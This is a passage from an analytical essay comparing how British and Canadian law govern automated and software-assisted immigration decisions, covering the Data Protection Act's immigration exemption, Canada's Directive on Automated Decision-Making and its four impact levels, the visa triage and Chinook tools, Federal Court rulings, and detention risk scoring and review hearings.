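The UK rules on automated decisions are not settled yet. The Information Commission replaced the ICO as data protection regulator on 30 September 2026, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The regulator must also write a statutory code on the subject, which Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) had expected by the end of the year. A code is needed, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the human involvement test inconsistently.

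### The immigration exemption

A person who wants to show that nobody reviewed their case needs the records, but British law lets the Home Office withhold some of them. The immigration exemption in the *Data Protection Act 2018* can suspend data rights, including the right to a copy of one's own data. It applies where using the right would be likely to harm "the maintenance of effective immigration control" (quoted in Open Rights Group, *Submission to European Commission on the operation of the UK’s immigration exemption*, 2021).

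The government has a reasonable argument for some exemption, because officers who plan to visit an address don't want to disclose the visit beforehand. But the same exemption could also hide the fact that they had the wrong address.

Open Rights Group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, challenged the exemption and won in the Court of Appeal. Since March 2024 the Home Office has had to decide case by case, and separately for each right, whether to apply it, so it can no longer lawfully refuse everyone in a category. *The Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024* also require it to record its reasons and tell the person about the decision, unless telling them could do harm. Anyone who doesn't learn that the exemption was used will find it hard to challenge.

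### Canada's directive and its four levels

Canada relies on an internal government policy, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019. It covers software that helps officials decide as well as software that decides alone, so a department can't avoid it by having an official sign off on the result.

Before using a system, a department must fill in and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire covering topics such as the people affected, the data, and how hard a wrong decision would be to reverse. The answers add up to a percentage, which places the system on one of four levels. The table shows the main duties in the original directive.

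| Level | Score | Expected effect | Who may decide | Explanation of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, easily reversed | The system alone | General information, e.g. on a website |
| II | 26 to 50% | Moderate, usually reversible | The system alone | On request |
| III | 51 to 75% | High, hard to reverse | A human must make the final decision | With the decision |
| IV | Over 75% | Very high, irreversible | A human must make the final decision | With the decision |

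Departments must also give notice in advance that they will use such a system, with more published detail at the higher levels.

A department that does well enough on questions about consultation, testing and similar safeguards gets a 15% deduction from its system's score. A system at 55% would then drop from level III to level II, and no human would have to make the final decision. Rewarding good preparation makes sense, but it would be better to base the human review rule on the unreduced score, because consulting more people beforehand doesn't make a wrong refusal easier to reverse.

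A score used to detain people should be rated level III or IV, because time spent in custody can't be given back. Even at those levels, the rule requires only that a human make the final decision, which ICE's officers also did.

### Fast approvals and bulk refusals

Canada's immigration department has a triage system for visitor visas, which developers built from past applications and their outcomes. The system picks out routine applications and can approve their eligibility automatically, though an officer still checks for any other bar to entry, such as a criminal record. All other applications go to an officer, and the department says the system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. The department rated the system at level II.

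If the system approves the eligibility of 400 applicants in 1,000, officers have 600 files left to examine. With the same total hours, they can spend two-thirds more time on each file. This arrangement resembles the release-only rule for detention scores.

It also has the same weakness, since an officer may be suspicious of any file that reaches her. Like other models trained on officials' decisions, it may repeat their habits. Applicants it passes over aren't automatically refused, but they wait longer and face more questions.

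Lawyers are more worried about Chinook, another tool in the same department. The Excel-based program pulls applicants' details into a spreadsheet so that an officer can work through many files without opening each one. It also helps officers write refusal notes from standard wording. The department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. That may well be true, but a spreadsheet can still change an officer's decision if it shows an applicant's income and leaves her covering letter in another system.

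The Federal Court has not accepted the use of Chinook as a reason in itself to overturn a refusal. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man who was refused a work permit to start a business argued that software had made the decision. The judge found that an officer had made it, using material that software had assembled. He held that the court had to assess whether the decision was fair and reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. In *Luk v. Canada* (2024), the court again declined to treat the use of Chinook as unfair in itself.

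This approach helps applicants because they don't have to understand a tool to win. If an officer refuses an application for "weak family ties" and the file shows a husband and three children at home, the court can set the refusal aside for ignoring the evidence. It works badly when the reasons look adequate. A standard sentence that fits thousands of applicants may be reasonable on paper even if the officer never read the file, and an applicant without the working spreadsheet will struggle to prove that the officer didn't read it. When the wording is generic, the court could ask for evidence of how the officer reached the decision, without ruling against software in general.

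### Canada's detention form

The Canada Border Services Agency scores detainees on a form called the National Risk Assessment for Detention. An officer adds points for facts such as a criminal record, violence or an earlier escape, and also notes vulnerabilities. The total guides where the detainee is held. For years, detainees with low scores usually went to an immigration holding centre and those with high scores to a provincial jail.

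The form therefore informs a different decision from the RCA's recommendation. Officers first decide to detain someone, for example because they think the person is unlikely to appear, and then use the form to decide where to hold them.

In a joint 2021 report on immigration detention and mental health in Canada, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International found that people with mental health conditions were more likely to be held in jails, and that the law set no standard for sending anyone there. An officer could mistake agitation caused by illness for a sign of danger, and a points form would record that judgment without correcting it.

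The provinces have since ended the agreements that let the agency use their jails. In 2024 Parliament allowed the agency to hold people it considers high-risk at federal prison sites instead, so a high risk rating can still mean much harsher conditions.

### What changes an officer's decision, and who can enforce it?

| Rule | What it changes for officials | What the person affected can do |
|---|---|---|
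| Britain's 2025 Act | They must really review a decision, or offer safeguards afterwards | Complain to the regulator or go to court |
| Britain's Equality Act | It limits how they may use nationality | Go to court, as JCWI did |
| Canada's directive | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Ask for an explanation |
| Canadian judicial review | Their reasons must fit the evidence | Ask the Federal Court to set the decision aside |
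| Canadian detention reviews | They must justify detention at a hearing | Answer the case for detention, without having to apply |

The Canadian directive probably does more to shape software before anyone uses it, because the department must publish an assessment first. In the visa system, officers no longer decide whether the most routine applicants are eligible, but a person still makes every refusal. Because the directive is a policy rather than a statute, a breach doesn't by itself entitle applicants to a new decision, though they can cite it as a sign of unfairness.

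The British Act gives people enforceable rights only if they can show that no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Home Office holds the evidence of this and may be able to withhold it. The 2020 challenge to the streaming tool did not need that evidence because it concerned the tool's use of nationality, and whether that was lawful did not depend on what officials did afterwards.

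An automatic hearing helps someone in detention more than either. In Canada an independent tribunal reviews immigration detention after 48 hours, again within the next seven days, and then at least every 30 days. In Britain detainees can apply for bail at any time, but the government only has to refer a case to a judge after four months, and some cases are exempt. If the student from the first section were detained in Canada, she could tell the tribunal about her aunt's flat within days, regardless of what any program had recommended. The tribunal could release her, but if it kept her in detention, it would generally have no authority over the form used to decide where she was held.
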